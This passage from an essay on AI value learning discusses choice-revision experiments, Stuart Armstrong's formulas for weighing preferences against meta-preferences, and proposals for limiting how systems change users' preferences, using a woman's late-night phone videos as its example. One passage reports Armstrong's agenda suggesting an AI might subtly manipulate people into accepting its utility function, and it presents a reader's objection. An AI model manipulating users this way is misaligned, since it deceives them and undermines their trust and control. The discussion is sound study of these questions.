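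The two experiments' results differed most on transitivity. Both experiments used the same picture to explain the rule, but people changed their lottery choices to fit it in 66% of conflicts in Ohio and in none of the 42 conflicts in Bonn.

The lotteries may account for much of this. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) point out in *Reconsidering mistakes* that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better on average and less risky. Someone who chose in a circle there had probably slipped and would be glad to correct it. The Bonn lotteries, by contrast, gave people a reason to choose in a circle. If regret were the whole explanation, violations should have looked less intentional in the format that hid which payoffs occurred together, but they didn't. The names for the rules, the missing opposites and the grouped revisions could also have mattered,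 but Herweg and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

People's willingness to correct their choices also depends on the rule. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time, adjusting for the fact that some people contributed many more conflicts than others. They found only two rules, transitivity and the rule about unchosen options, that people were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit than they were for the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence, branch independence and dominance are harder to apply because they involve combining probabilities, so people may not recognise a violation when they see one.

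They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it, but this fits the table less well. Participants dropped independence in only 16% of conflicts, and in 47% they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Someone who rejected the rule could have removed it with a click. The finding for consistency is also weak because it compares 52 conflicts involving the ordinary rule, most of which people corrected, to only seven involving its opposite.

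Bayle and colleagues then tested the unchosen-options rule on 451 people online. Among those who had endorsed the rule and broken it, the average person corrected 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference supports Nielsen and Rehbeck, but 21% is well below the 71% found in their laboratory. The online endorsements may also have meant less, because 78% of people accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

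### Treating the last answer as the true one

The strongest evidence that people move towards the rules comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), a study that repeatedly asked people to reconsider their choices. It gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same investment could appear as a single lottery or as a lottery whose prizes were other lotteries. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the researchers showed her both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either choice, both or neither.

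The researchers also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether students would change any choice they were asked about. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised conflicting choices 46.0% of the time and agreeing ones only 1.9% of the time. By the end of that session, inconsistencies between versions had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

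These changes are large, and willingness to press buttons can't explain them. But students may have taken being shown two conflicting choices as a hint that the choices ought to agree. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The pairs that already agreed can't fully rule it out, because they gave students nothing to correct.

In one exception to the trend, students did not become more consistent about a rule that says to ignore certain things that might have happened but didn't. Perhaps some people do care about what might have been, as Allais's defenders and the regret-averse chooser would say. If so, a researcher who removed every inconsistency would also remove something that matters to them.

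Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. Nielsen and Rehbeck make a similar assumption, reasoning that people have more information when they revise. This is plausible for the dominance lotteries, where a person who notices the better option has learned something. It is less plausible for Humphrey and Kruse's participants, whose last answers depended partly on which argument they had read. A researcher could therefore shift those answers toward or away from independence by choosing whether to stop after Savage's argument or Allais's.

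An engineer could build the same kind of screen into the woman's phone. It would display her wish not to want the videos beside her record of watching them, and let her change her plans, withdraw the wish or keep both. Her answer would be evidence because she would be responding to the conflict itself, and the experiments suggest that people often resolve such conflicts when they get the chance. But if she kept both, as people did in more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, her answer would not settle whether the phone should show her videos at midnight.

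She also already knows about her conflict, unlike most of the people in these experiments, who were often discovering theirs for the first time. Nothing suggests that they craved the lotteries they gave up. She could side with her wish at noon, withdraw it at midnight and restore it the next day without learning anything new, so her last answer would depend on when the engineer stopped asking.

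## Can preferences and meta-preferences be weighed in one formula?

An engineer who can't rely on the woman's last answer could collect all her attitudes, including her wish not to want the videos, and combine them in a formula. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants, worked on such a formula for several years. He wanted a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome and can therefore serve as a system's reward function.

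Armstrong changed his rule for meta-preferences twice. Around 2016, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he let a higher-level preference override all lower ones. In 2018 he gave every preference a weight and let preferences raise or lower one another's weights. His 2019 research agenda kept the weights but ordered the meta-preferences so that each one affected only those below it. A higher preference no longer always overrode a lower one. For example, a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behavior need not override a strong love for a particular person.

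### How the 2018 formula works

Armstrong's 2018 post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, starts from all the statements about values that a person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". An AI weights each statement by how strongly the person accepts it. It also scores how far each statement endorses an outcome, such as being slim, or another statement, from −1 (complete disapproval) to 1 (complete approval). A statement that endorses or disowns another statement is a meta-value.

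Disowning a want is different from having the opposite want. Armstrong explained this to a confused reader by saying that someone may want to be thin, want to be fat, or not want to care about their weight. The third attitude can reduce the importance of being thin to zero but can't make it negative, because people who stop caring about their weight don't start wanting to be fat. Similarly, the woman's wish could cancel her liking for the videos, but any reason to keep her away from them would have to come from something else, such as her need for sleep.

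To see the formula at work on bacon and slimness, let liking bacon have a weight of 0.6 and wanting to be slim a weight of 0.4. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If nothing else counts, bacon wins. Now add one of Armstrong's own meta-values, that short-term values are less important, with a weight of 0.5 and an endorsement of −0.8 for liking bacon. Applying it reduces the weight of bacon to

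0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.2

and slimness wins.

This calculation applies the meta-value before anything else. Armstrong doesn't assume that meta-values go first. His procedure lines up all the statements in some order and works along the line, giving each one an adjusted weight:

adjusted weight = own weight + sum of (adjusted weight × endorsement) for all earlier statements

If the result is negative, the adjusted weight is zero. The procedure repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Three statements have six possible orders. In three of them the meta-value comes before bacon, so bacon's weight falls to 0.2. In the other three it comes after, so bacon keeps its 0.6. The average is 0.4, equal to the weight of slimness.

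| Treatment of the meta-value | Weight of bacon | Weight of slimness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.6 | 0.4 | Bacon |
| Apply it first | 0.2 | 0.4 | Slimness |
| Average over all orders | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |

All three rows describe the same person with the same attitudes, held equally strongly.

Armstrong tells readers who don't care for mathematics to skip the averaging, because "there is no real insight here". He wanted a method that gives an answer even when statements refer to each other in a circle. Suppose the woman's wish to be disciplined has a weight of 0.6, her wish to be easygoing has a weight of 0.4, and each includes a complete rejection of the other. Neither is on a higher level, so a top-down rule has nowhere to start. If the wish for discipline is applied first, it keeps its 0.6 and the other falls to zero. If the easygoing wish is applied first, it keeps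 its 0.4 and discipline falls to 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives discipline 0.4 and being easygoing 0.2.

But because the formula averages over the orders, a single meta-value can never remove more than half the weight of a disowned want, however strong the meta-value is. The want comes before the meta-value in half of the orders, and in those it keeps its full weight. Suppose an addict's craving has a weight of 0.9 and his wish to be healthy has a weight of 0.4. However much he hates the craving, it keeps a weight of at least 0.45, so the formula still ranks the drug above his health.

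The result also depends on how many times a value is recorded. If the AI records the meta-value about short-term wants twice, in slightly different words, bacon comes before both copies in a third of the orders, between them in a third, and after both in a third. Its adjusted weights in these cases are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which average about 0.27, so slimness now wins. An engineer would have to decide when two remarks express the same value.

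The formula also uses this kind of meta-value only to discount another want. The discount would lead a system to serve less bacon, but unlike the earlier penalty on the woman's craving, it gives the system no reason to get rid of the appetite itself.

### Weights that depend on the future

People have no settled view on many things, so Armstrong bases the weights on what they would come to think. In his example, someone who first hears of liposuction as a way for lazy people to cheat may oppose it, but may favor it after hearing that efficient people use it. The formula averages the weight of a value over futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggests discounting later days by a factor of 0.999 per day. Armstrong calls the choice of futures vitally important and admits that he hasn't yet established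 how to make it.

Looking ahead can correct a mistake about what someone wants. Few people want to be slim for its own sake, and many expect it to make them healthier or happier. If becoming slim would disappoint them, the formula gives less weight to slimness and more to whatever they hoped it would bring.

The same forecast can weaken a meta-preference. Armstrong describes someone who now sees himself as disciplined but will find slimming unpleasant, give up, and learn to accept his flaws. The AI foresees this and gives his wish to be slim a low weight from the start. Suppose the meta-value about short-term wants also fades, from a weight of 0.5 in the first year to zero afterwards. At a discount of 0.999 a day, the first year makes up about 31% of the total, so the meta-value gets a weight of about 0.15. Averaging over the orders then gives bacon 0.54, and bacon wins again. The formula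 treats the person the same whether he has become wiser or simply worn himself out, unless the engineer rules out one of these cases when choosing the futures.

People can also have views about how to combine values. A philosopher may want the result to be simple. Armstrong lets people endorse or disown whole methods of combination, and his formula mixes the methods accordingly. But it still uses his original method to weigh those views. He doubts that many people have strong opinions on the subject and suspects that those who do mostly want some particular value to win. When a reader asked him to explain his choices, he replied that not all of them had "deep philosophical justifications". He was aiming for an adequate result and hoped that each person's own meta-values would justify it.

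### The 2019 research agenda

Armstrong developed these ideas into a research agenda, which he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda begins with partial preferences, the comparisons people make between imagined situations. The AI groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. If someone would rather see tonight's film with a friend than alone, the AI groups this with her other preferences about films and friends. It then has to work out whether meeting the friend in virtual reality would count as being together.

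Next, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale, because "fun" and "rest" have no shared unit. Armstrong's method gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. Suppose the woman rates three kinds of night:

| Night | Fun | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Watching videos | 9 | 0 |
| Sleeping | 3 | 8 |
| Lying awake in the dark | 0 | 1 |

If the AI considers only videos and sleep, the averages are 6 for fun and 4 for rest. On the new scale, videos score 2 points higher than sleep for fun and 2 points lower for rest, so if she cares equally about both, the result is a tie. If the AI also considers lying awake, the averages fall to 4 and 3. Videos now score 1.2 points higher for fun and 1.6 lower for rest, so sleep wins. Adding an option she would never choose has changed the result between the other two, much as the option of cherry pie changed Sidney Morgenbesser's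 choice between two other pies. Armstrong says he failed to find a scaling method with all the formal properties one would want, but he considers several methods acceptable.

The AI then multiplies each scaled preference by its strength and combines the results. It adds preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. For preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, it uses a smoothed version of the lowest score, because Armstrong thinks these preferences are more fragile. If one way of life gave the woman 9 points for being disciplined and 1 for being warm, and another gave her 4 for each, adding would favor the first by 10 to 8, while taking the lowest score would favor the second by 4 to 1.

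Meta-preferences adjust the weights of the preferences below them. By default, the procedure does not favor long-term wants over short-term ones, but many people think long-term wants should count for more, and their meta-preferences would give those wants more weight. Strong meta-preferences can also change the procedure itself.

The woman's wish not to want the videos fits into two places in this scheme. As a meta-preference, it lowers the weight of her liking for videos. As a preference about her identity, it is a separate goal, which the system can pursue by changing her so that she doesn't crave them. An engineer who enters it in both places may count it twice.

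### Adequate instead of elegant

Armstrong thinks that most attempts to resolve human values try to be too elegant. Some people reduce all values to one, such as pleasure, and others analyze a tiny part of the problem in great detail, as in the many papers about runaway trolleys. In his 2018 post, he asks only for an adequate result. It must not lead to disaster, as judged by the person's current values, and a strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it unless the person's other values firmly conflict with that value.

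Armstrong also distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences no longer conflict, because someone can reach it by having very simple preferences, or none. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines a version of himself who wishes to be more compassionate. Each new self extends his compassion further and wishes to extend it again. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes people because they damage mountains. Each self approves of the next, so every step satisfies the meta-preference for compassion. Armstrong wants a result that stays close to where the person started, even if it is messier.

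His main protection against disaster is to include everything the person cares about. If some combination of preferences about pain and freedom favored killing everyone, the person's strong objection to killing everyone would also be in the sum. He also wants to avoid worlds in which familiar moral categories break down. He imagines a race bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Our objections to slavery usually assume that slaves are unwilling, so it is hard to say what our existing preferences imply about this case. Star Trek, by contrast, counts as familiar because its writers built its dilemmas from concepts viewers already had.

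Armstrong expects small changes to the method to have little effect on how good the result is, even if they change what happens. Someone who is evenly torn between two moral theories wouldn't think it a catastrophe if the AI split the weight 45 to 55. The bacon example gives this some support. Suppose that eating bacon only at weekends provides 70% of the pleasure of eating it every day and 70% of the slimness of never eating it. Then the weekend option scores highest under all three sets of weights in the earlier table, so it doesn't matter which set the engineer uses.

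That depends on how good the compromise is. If weekends provide only 55% of each benefit, bacon every day scores highest when the meta-value is ignored (0.60 against 0.55), no bacon scores highest when it is applied first (0.40 against 0.33), and weekends score highest when the two are averaged (0.44 against 0.40). Armstrong would probably call all three outcomes adequate, since none is a disaster, but people who struggle with what they eat do care which one they get.

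A compromise of half an hour of videos could give the woman most of the enjoyment and still leave time for sleep, provided that something stopped her at the half hour. Her wish to be free of the craving is harder to satisfy partially, because half an hour every night may be enough to sustain the craving. Armstrong discussed the limits of compromise with Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He argued that most values can coexist because people get less and less from having more of one thing. A desire for paperclips, for example, is compatible with a desire for people to flourish. He conceded that this doesn't work for values that are exact opposites, such as wanting suffering and wanting to prevent it.

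### Extending preferences to unfamiliar cases

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and the difficulty of automating philosophy, doubted that an AI could extend partial preferences in the way the agenda requires. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. Dai gave the example of valuing positive conscious experiences. To turn this into a preference about every possible world, an AI would have to tell whether any given physical system contains a mind having a good experience. Nobody knows how to do that, and Dai saw no reason to think that grouping similar preferences would help.

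Armstrong replied that this difficulty belongs to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what the symbols in a person's head refer to, and he agreed that machine learning can't do that step yet. His reply moves the problem without making it smaller. The problem matters less in the woman's case, because videos and sleep are familiar, than it does for an AI that could create new kinds of minds.

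Dai also objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, so a procedure that relies on them could end badly. Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to the preferences in those cases. This would help with Huckleberry Finn, but somebody would still have to recognize which meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong accepts that the procedure corrects a person's factual errors but not their cruelty. He would deal with cruelty later, when combining the preferences of different people. Even then, he finds it unclear where to draw the line between harmless preferences, such as wanting someone to lose at chess, and harmful ones, such as wanting them to die in boiling acid.

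### Does it have to be a utility function?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes representing values in this way. A utility function cannot represent values that are incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one is worth a given amount of the other. The paper also questions whether people or AI systems ought to maximize expected utility. On this view, the woman's enjoyment and her wish to be a different kind of person may be incommensurable, and a weight of 0.4 for each would then be made up.

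Armstrong wants to give people utility functions because these would be stable, though he doesn't claim that people already have them. Someone with circular preferences will eventually notice and stop accepting offers, and where she ends up depends on the order of the offers. As people gain more control over their own minds, he expects similar pressures to push them towards utility functions anyway, and he would rather choose a good one now than leave it to chance. He adds that a utility function can represent almost anything, including a rule never to lie, by assigning 1 to histories without lies and 0 to all others. It can also represent someone's wish for her preferences to depend on the order in which she meets things.

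This flexibility addresses the complaint that utility functions are too simple, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate where a person has none. Armstrong conceded in 2022 that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for people who have never worked it out, and that several answers are possible. He takes comfort that most of those answers lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without people. That is a good reason not to fear the wrong exchange rate in extreme cases. But when the woman's phone can either lock or stay open at midnight, any exchange rate will favor one side unless it produces an exact tie.

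### No correct answer to check against

Engineers usually test a method by comparing its results with the right ones, for example by checking whether an image classifier labels dogs as dogs. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Armstrong in 2019, raised the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that huge amounts of computation have usually beaten methods into which people built their own knowledge. By that lesson, a large enough model might combine preferences better than Armstrong's hand-made steps. Armstrong replied that the lesson applies where we can recognize success, but when combining preferences, "There is no ideal outcome to compare with." No amount of data would show whether a simpler set of values is better than a complicated one, because that is a judgment about which values to keep.

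In Armstrong's account, the AI constructs the utility function rather than discovering it. The rules for combining preferences involve many choices, which he wrote down so that others could see them and object.

Charlie Steiner goes further in *Goodhart*, which sums up a series of posts about learning values. In his view, someone's wants can be described in several reasonable ways, even with complete knowledge of their brain, and no hidden fact makes one description the true one. He concludes that researchers should learn how to do value learning "without needing True Values at all". An AI should instead model people the way they want to be modeled. It behaves badly if it interprets them in a way that conflicts with their meta-preferences, or settles disagreements between interpretations in a way they dislike.

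Steiner acknowledges that his standard is circular, because an AI needs some interpretation of a person to find out how she wants it to interpret her. He thinks this is acceptable. But as with the fixed points he described, the result may depend on where the AI starts, for example with the woman's statements at noon or her choices at midnight. Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit higher-order preferences and how to turn them into changes in the learning procedure.

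Steiner agrees with Armstrong on much and credits him with the ideas that human preferences are underdefined and that an AI can pick something that seems good to us. But Steiner is less interested than Armstrong in building a utility function with existing tools, and has more hope for new methods that could learn the whole structure of a model of a person.

### People who reject the answer

Armstrong expects the woman to say no when the AI finishes its work and tells her what she really wants. The 2018 post discusses this under "You're not the boss of me!", and in 2019 he named it as one of his two greatest worries about the agenda. He thinks everyone dislikes, to some degree, having someone else judge their values, and he considers this a perfectly good meta-preference. As he put it, "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used." But no formula can fully satisfy a preference to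 reject whatever the formula produces.

Other preferences also refer to the procedure. For example, a rule that simple meta-preferences should count for less is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight. The 2018 formula avoids the most direct cases by not letting any value endorse or disown itself, and the 2019 agenda avoids circles by letting each meta-preference refer only to those below it. These restrictions guarantee an answer by leaving out some of what people think.

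In 2018, Armstrong suggested that if a person would object equally to every possible answer, the AI may as well ignore the objection, because it doesn't help to choose between them. If she would object more to some answers than to others, the AI can take the difference into account. An engineer could try this with the woman by showing her one summary that favors sleep and another that favors videos. But if she rejects both equally, she may not want a machine to settle the matter, and a system that ignored her objection would settle it anyway.

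The agenda suggests involving people in constructing the utility function so that they are more likely to accept it. It also suggests that, if everyone were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the function when they disagreed with it, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The reader's approach seems better for the woman, because her agreement would be poor evidence that the formula was right if the system had manipulated her into agreeing.

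Armstrong's other major worry was that people want to keep growing morally, which is hard to combine with a fixed utility function. Suppose the AI predicts that one of a woman's values will end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, each equally likely. It uses the average, 5, but her actual weight will be 0 or 10, so she will disagree with the AI either way. If she also wants to agree with it, the AI has a reason to steer her towards 5. Armstrong showed that some kinds of growth, such as learning new facts, could continue, but admitted that this doesn't cover everything people mean by moral improvement.

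### What became of the program

In 2019, Armstrong gave the agenda about a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. He called it version 0.9 and asked for criticism before he finished it.

By September 2022 he had moved to a company called Aligned AI and was working on a narrower problem, which he calls concept extrapolation. It concerns what an AI should do when the concepts behind its goals no longer fit the world. In one test, a program learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It then gets smiling faces labeled "sad". The program should detect that the expression and the word no longer match, and produce one version of its goal based on the expression and another based on the word.

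This is a modest form of the task that worried Dai, and the woman's preferences could conflict in the same way. She has always gone to sleep by putting down her phone, so her wish for sleep and her wish to be off the phone have never conflicted. An app that plays rain sounds to help her sleep would make them conflict, because she would have to use her phone. A program like Armstrong's could list both interpretations, but it would still need a basis for choosing one.

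The program he described to Filan sorts images and doesn't combine anyone's preferences. He hoped to extend the method to systems that act, and he thought experiments would be more informative than theory at that stage. He mentioned two ways an AI might handle meta-preferences. It could extend a person's low-level values first and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and fit the rest to them. He said of these and several other options that "we don't really know which ones will be better".

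## Can a system act well without ranking them?

If nobody can say how to weigh the woman's enjoyment against her wish, perhaps her phone can act well without weighing them. People help friends who are divided about what they want without working out what each want is worth. A system might do the same by staying uncertain, limiting how far it changes her, following the norms of a good assistant, or following principles its developer has written down.

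### Staying uncertain

Physicists don't have to choose between two theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change the odds between this theory and Einstein's, but the odds don't matter in practice, because both theories give the same answer to every calculation. Observation can't change the odds between the sleep and video accounts of the woman either, but those odds do matter, because a system that acts on the sleep account will lock her phone and one that acts on the video account won't.

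A commenter on the post suggests that software might conclude a coffee drinker would rather not need coffee and is mistaken to drink it. It might also conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since anyone who tried it would then act as if they wanted more. Most of us would give the heroin account a tiny probability, but that relies on a judgment we already had.

A system could keep both accounts of the woman and choose the action with the higher expected value. Suppose its credence is 0.6 that watching is what counts and 0.4 that sleep is. Let W be how much better watching is than sleeping if watching is what counts, and S how much better sleeping is if sleep is what counts. Then:

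expected advantage of watching = 0.6W − 0.4S

The system locks the phone only if S is more than 1.5 times W. Her behavior doesn't determine that ratio, because doubling every number in the sleep reward function doubles S and fits her choices equally well. If an engineer puts both reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, W and S are equal and the phone stays unlocked. Another engineer might reason that an hour of fun leaves her tired for a whole day and set S at twice W, in which case the system locks the phone. The uncertain system therefore depends on two normative assumptions, one about the starting odds and one about the common scale.

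Uncertainty gives a system a reason to ask, which is part of the appeal of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose W and S are both 1, and the worse action is worth 0. If the system acts on its credences, it leaves the phone open and expects 0.6. If her answer would reveal which account is right, it can expect 1, so asking is worth 0.4. But if she would say "let me watch" at midnight whichever account is right, her answer doesn't change the odds, and asking is worth nothing.

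Deferring therefore helps most when she knows something the system doesn't. She may have tomorrow off, or she may be watching because bad news is keeping her awake. Her reasons can also help the system interpret a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences over time, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. There is a case for following later decisions if they reflect more thought about the same information. To tell the two kinds of change apart, the system has to know why the preferences changed.

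A better reason to defer to her is that it is her phone and her night, so perhaps her decision should stand even if it gives the system no new evidence. This principle is respectable, but it is a normative assumption. It also leaves the engineer to choose between the decision she made at noon and the one she makes at midnight.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) proposes that when evidence can't settle a question, we should adopt the assumption that does the least damage if it is wrong. Worley has in mind artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-like abilities, where wrongly trusting a design could be catastrophic and wrongly rejecting one would do much less harm. The advice is good when one error is that much worse than the other, as with heroin. For the woman, one error means losing sleep, and the other means losing an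 evening she enjoyed and some control over her own phone. To decide which is worse, we have to go back to W and S.

### Which self does the scoring?

A system can also change the attitudes it is uncertain about. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ for a person's reward function in cognitive state θ, which the system's actions can alter. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose which of those functions to use to score each step.

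In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energized, and in that state she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes or stays tired. Over three steps, the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results:

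| Rule | Whose reward function scores a step | Total for nudging | Total for leaving her alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at that step | 100 | 30 | Nudge |
| Final | Hers at the end | 300 | 30 | Nudge |
| Initial | Hers at the start | −300 | 30 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had by then without the system | −300 | 30 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at that step, but the system may not alter how she would have changed | Not allowed | 30 | Leave alone |
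| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | −100 | 10 | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One that the designer picks | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with inaction | Not allowed | 30 and −300 | Leave alone |

Diana's example has the same numbers as that of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, but a different story. So the real-time and final rules get Diana off the couch but also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while five other rules keep Bob from becoming one but leave Diana on the couch. Only the privileged rule can treat the two differently, if a designer picks a reward function separately for each.

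The cautious rules can also fail in ways that Diana's case doesn't show. A therapy chatbot that keeps to a client's initial reward function may encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought he arrived with. A system that sticks to initial preferences can also still change someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, and he then hates the life. The assistant should still keep him working as a poet, according to his original reward function. The myopic rule handles clickbait poorly, because clickbait brings an immediate reward but loses the reader's trust later.

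ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight for the woman, because it needs no exchange rate. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns according to R_θ. The rule allows a policy only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

It then picks an allowed policy that cannot be improved for one θ without becoming worse for another. For each of a person's possible selves, the policy is compared only with inaction, and only on that self's own scale. If the phone could find her better videos at nine o'clock, so that she enjoyed her evening and still went to bed on time, the policy would be acceptable under both accounts of her, and the system could go ahead.

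At midnight there may be no such option, and the rule then requires the system to do nothing. If the phone is already playing clips, doing nothing means another clip plays. If it shipped with a midnight shutdown, doing nothing would mean letting it turn off, and the same rule would protect her sleep. Whoever defines inaction therefore determines which outcome she gets. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and advise extra caution about influencing people in those cases.

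Another objection is that the trainer is paternalistic. Even if the energized Diana represents her "higher self", she may have good reason not to want anybody bothering her, and a trainer should respect that. The objection is strongest if the trainer acts on its maker's idea of a good evening, and weaker if Diana installed it because she wanted nudges when she was tired. Even then, the trainer bothers the tired Diana, who scores every nudge at −100.

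### Limits instead of scores

Carroll and colleagues admit that in their model the only way a person can express a view about being influenced is indirectly, through the ordinary rewards. *Constructive Alignment* represents such views separately, as limits on which policies a system may choose. Within those limits, the system looks for the policy that does best by its estimate of a person's well-being. Kanwal and Tran call the limits meta-preferences, but they are general rules from the designer about how a system may change people, and they do not include the woman's own wish about her craving.

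One limit concerns inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran describe people as having layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. Let D_t measure how strongly the layers disagree at time t, for example by how different the actions are that each would recommend. A policy is allowed only if

D_0 + γD_1 + γ²D_2 + … ≤ ε

Here γ, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. The system can meet this limit either by curing the woman's craving or by talking her out of her guilt, just as it could with a penalty that applies only while she minds the craving. Kanwal and Tran write that systems should help bring people's choices into line with their deeper commitments, which favors curing the craving, but their formula doesn't require it.

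Another limit restricts influence. It compares her preferences under the system's policy with what they would have been under a baseline policy, and adds up the distances:

total influence = distance in week 1 + distance in week 2 + … ≤ B

Suppose we rate her craving from 0 to 10, and it would stay at 8 without help. A program that brings it down to 5 and keeps it there uses 3 points of the budget every week. If B is 30, the program exceeds the budget in week eleven, although her craving hasn't changed since week one. A program that cut the craving to 2 for four weeks and then let it return would use only 24 points. A fixed budget therefore penalizes lasting change, even when she asked for it.

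Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance from the baseline in any single period. They describe the cap as a way to limit the speed of change, but as written it would also stop a slow change that ended up too far from the baseline.

The limit on false beliefs is easier to defend. It forbids a system from doing anything expected to increase the errors in the factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would rule out an assistant making its user content with a bad diet by telling him it was harmless, even if he later approved of what the assistant did, but it would still allow the assistant to persuade him, without saying anything false, to care less about his health. A further condition requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. A lock that she can dismiss leaves her more options for the next few minutes than one she can't, but if she dismisses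 it and stays up until two in the morning, she can no longer get a full night's sleep.

The strongest argument for this approach is that designers can agree to forbid manipulation and deception without agreeing on how anyone should spend her evenings. The limits are also explicit, so outsiders can argue about ε and B. They reduce the harm a bad ranking can do, but the system still needs a ranking because, within the limits, it pursues its estimate of her well-being, and that estimate has to weigh her enjoyment against her rest.

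Kanwal and Tran say that their five limits are normative choices and not the only possible ones. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may be wrong. That exception could easily include the woman. Her craving grew while an app was choosing her videos, so even "without help" she has already been influenced by a system. An engineer could choose an earlier baseline, such as her preferences before she installed the app, but then somebody has to decide how far back to go.

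### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning a system with norms suited to its role instead of with a person's preferences. It argues that developers already do this to some extent. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful by some standard, rather than which they would enjoy more.

In a narrow role, a single scale may do no harm. People shopping for groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a reward function can describe what they want well enough. Trouble starts when one system covers many roles. Suppose the woman's phone has an entertainment mode and a bedtime mode, and the system adds up rewards across both:

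total = sum of R(situation, mode) over time

If a good evening scores 9 in entertainment mode and 6 in bedtime mode, the system gains 3 by persuading her not to switch to bedtime mode. The paper's remedy is to give the system preferences only within a fixed schedule of modes. It would prefer a good bedtime evening to a poor one, and likewise for entertainment evenings, but it would have no preference between the two kinds.

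Having no preference between the two modes is different from scoring them equally. If both scored 9, a slightly funnier video would break the tie and give the system a reason to keep the woman in entertainment mode. Under the proposal, the system favors neither mode, even when the video is funnier. Of all the designs here, this comes closest to acting without a ranking. However, according to the paper, it is unclear how to build such a system at scale. Someone also still has to set the mode. If the woman can change it at midnight, she will probably choose entertainment, and if bedtime mode holds until morning, her decision at noon prevails.

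The paper describes an ideal general assistant that doesn't presume to know what someone wants and recognizes that some choices are hard because neither option is clearly better. In those cases, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about the answer. It also understands that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and considers everyone else who might be affected.

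This gives sensible guidance in many cases, but at midnight its guidance conflicts. Respecting the woman's choice favors leaving the phone open, while giving her values priority over her requests favors locking it, provided that her wish expresses her values and her choice to watch does not. The paper leaves the detailed norms for society to decide, so whoever takes part in that decision makes the normative assumption instead of the engineer.

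The best defense of acting without a ranking is that people do it all the time. Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight of their rules but remain "cautiously optimistic" because we generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to serve somebody whose preferences change. A considerate roommate might say, "You told me you wanted to be asleep by now," and say no more. A phone could do the same, and this may well be better than anything a formula would recommend. But two people can both be good friends and still disagree, as the woman's two friends do about her lock.

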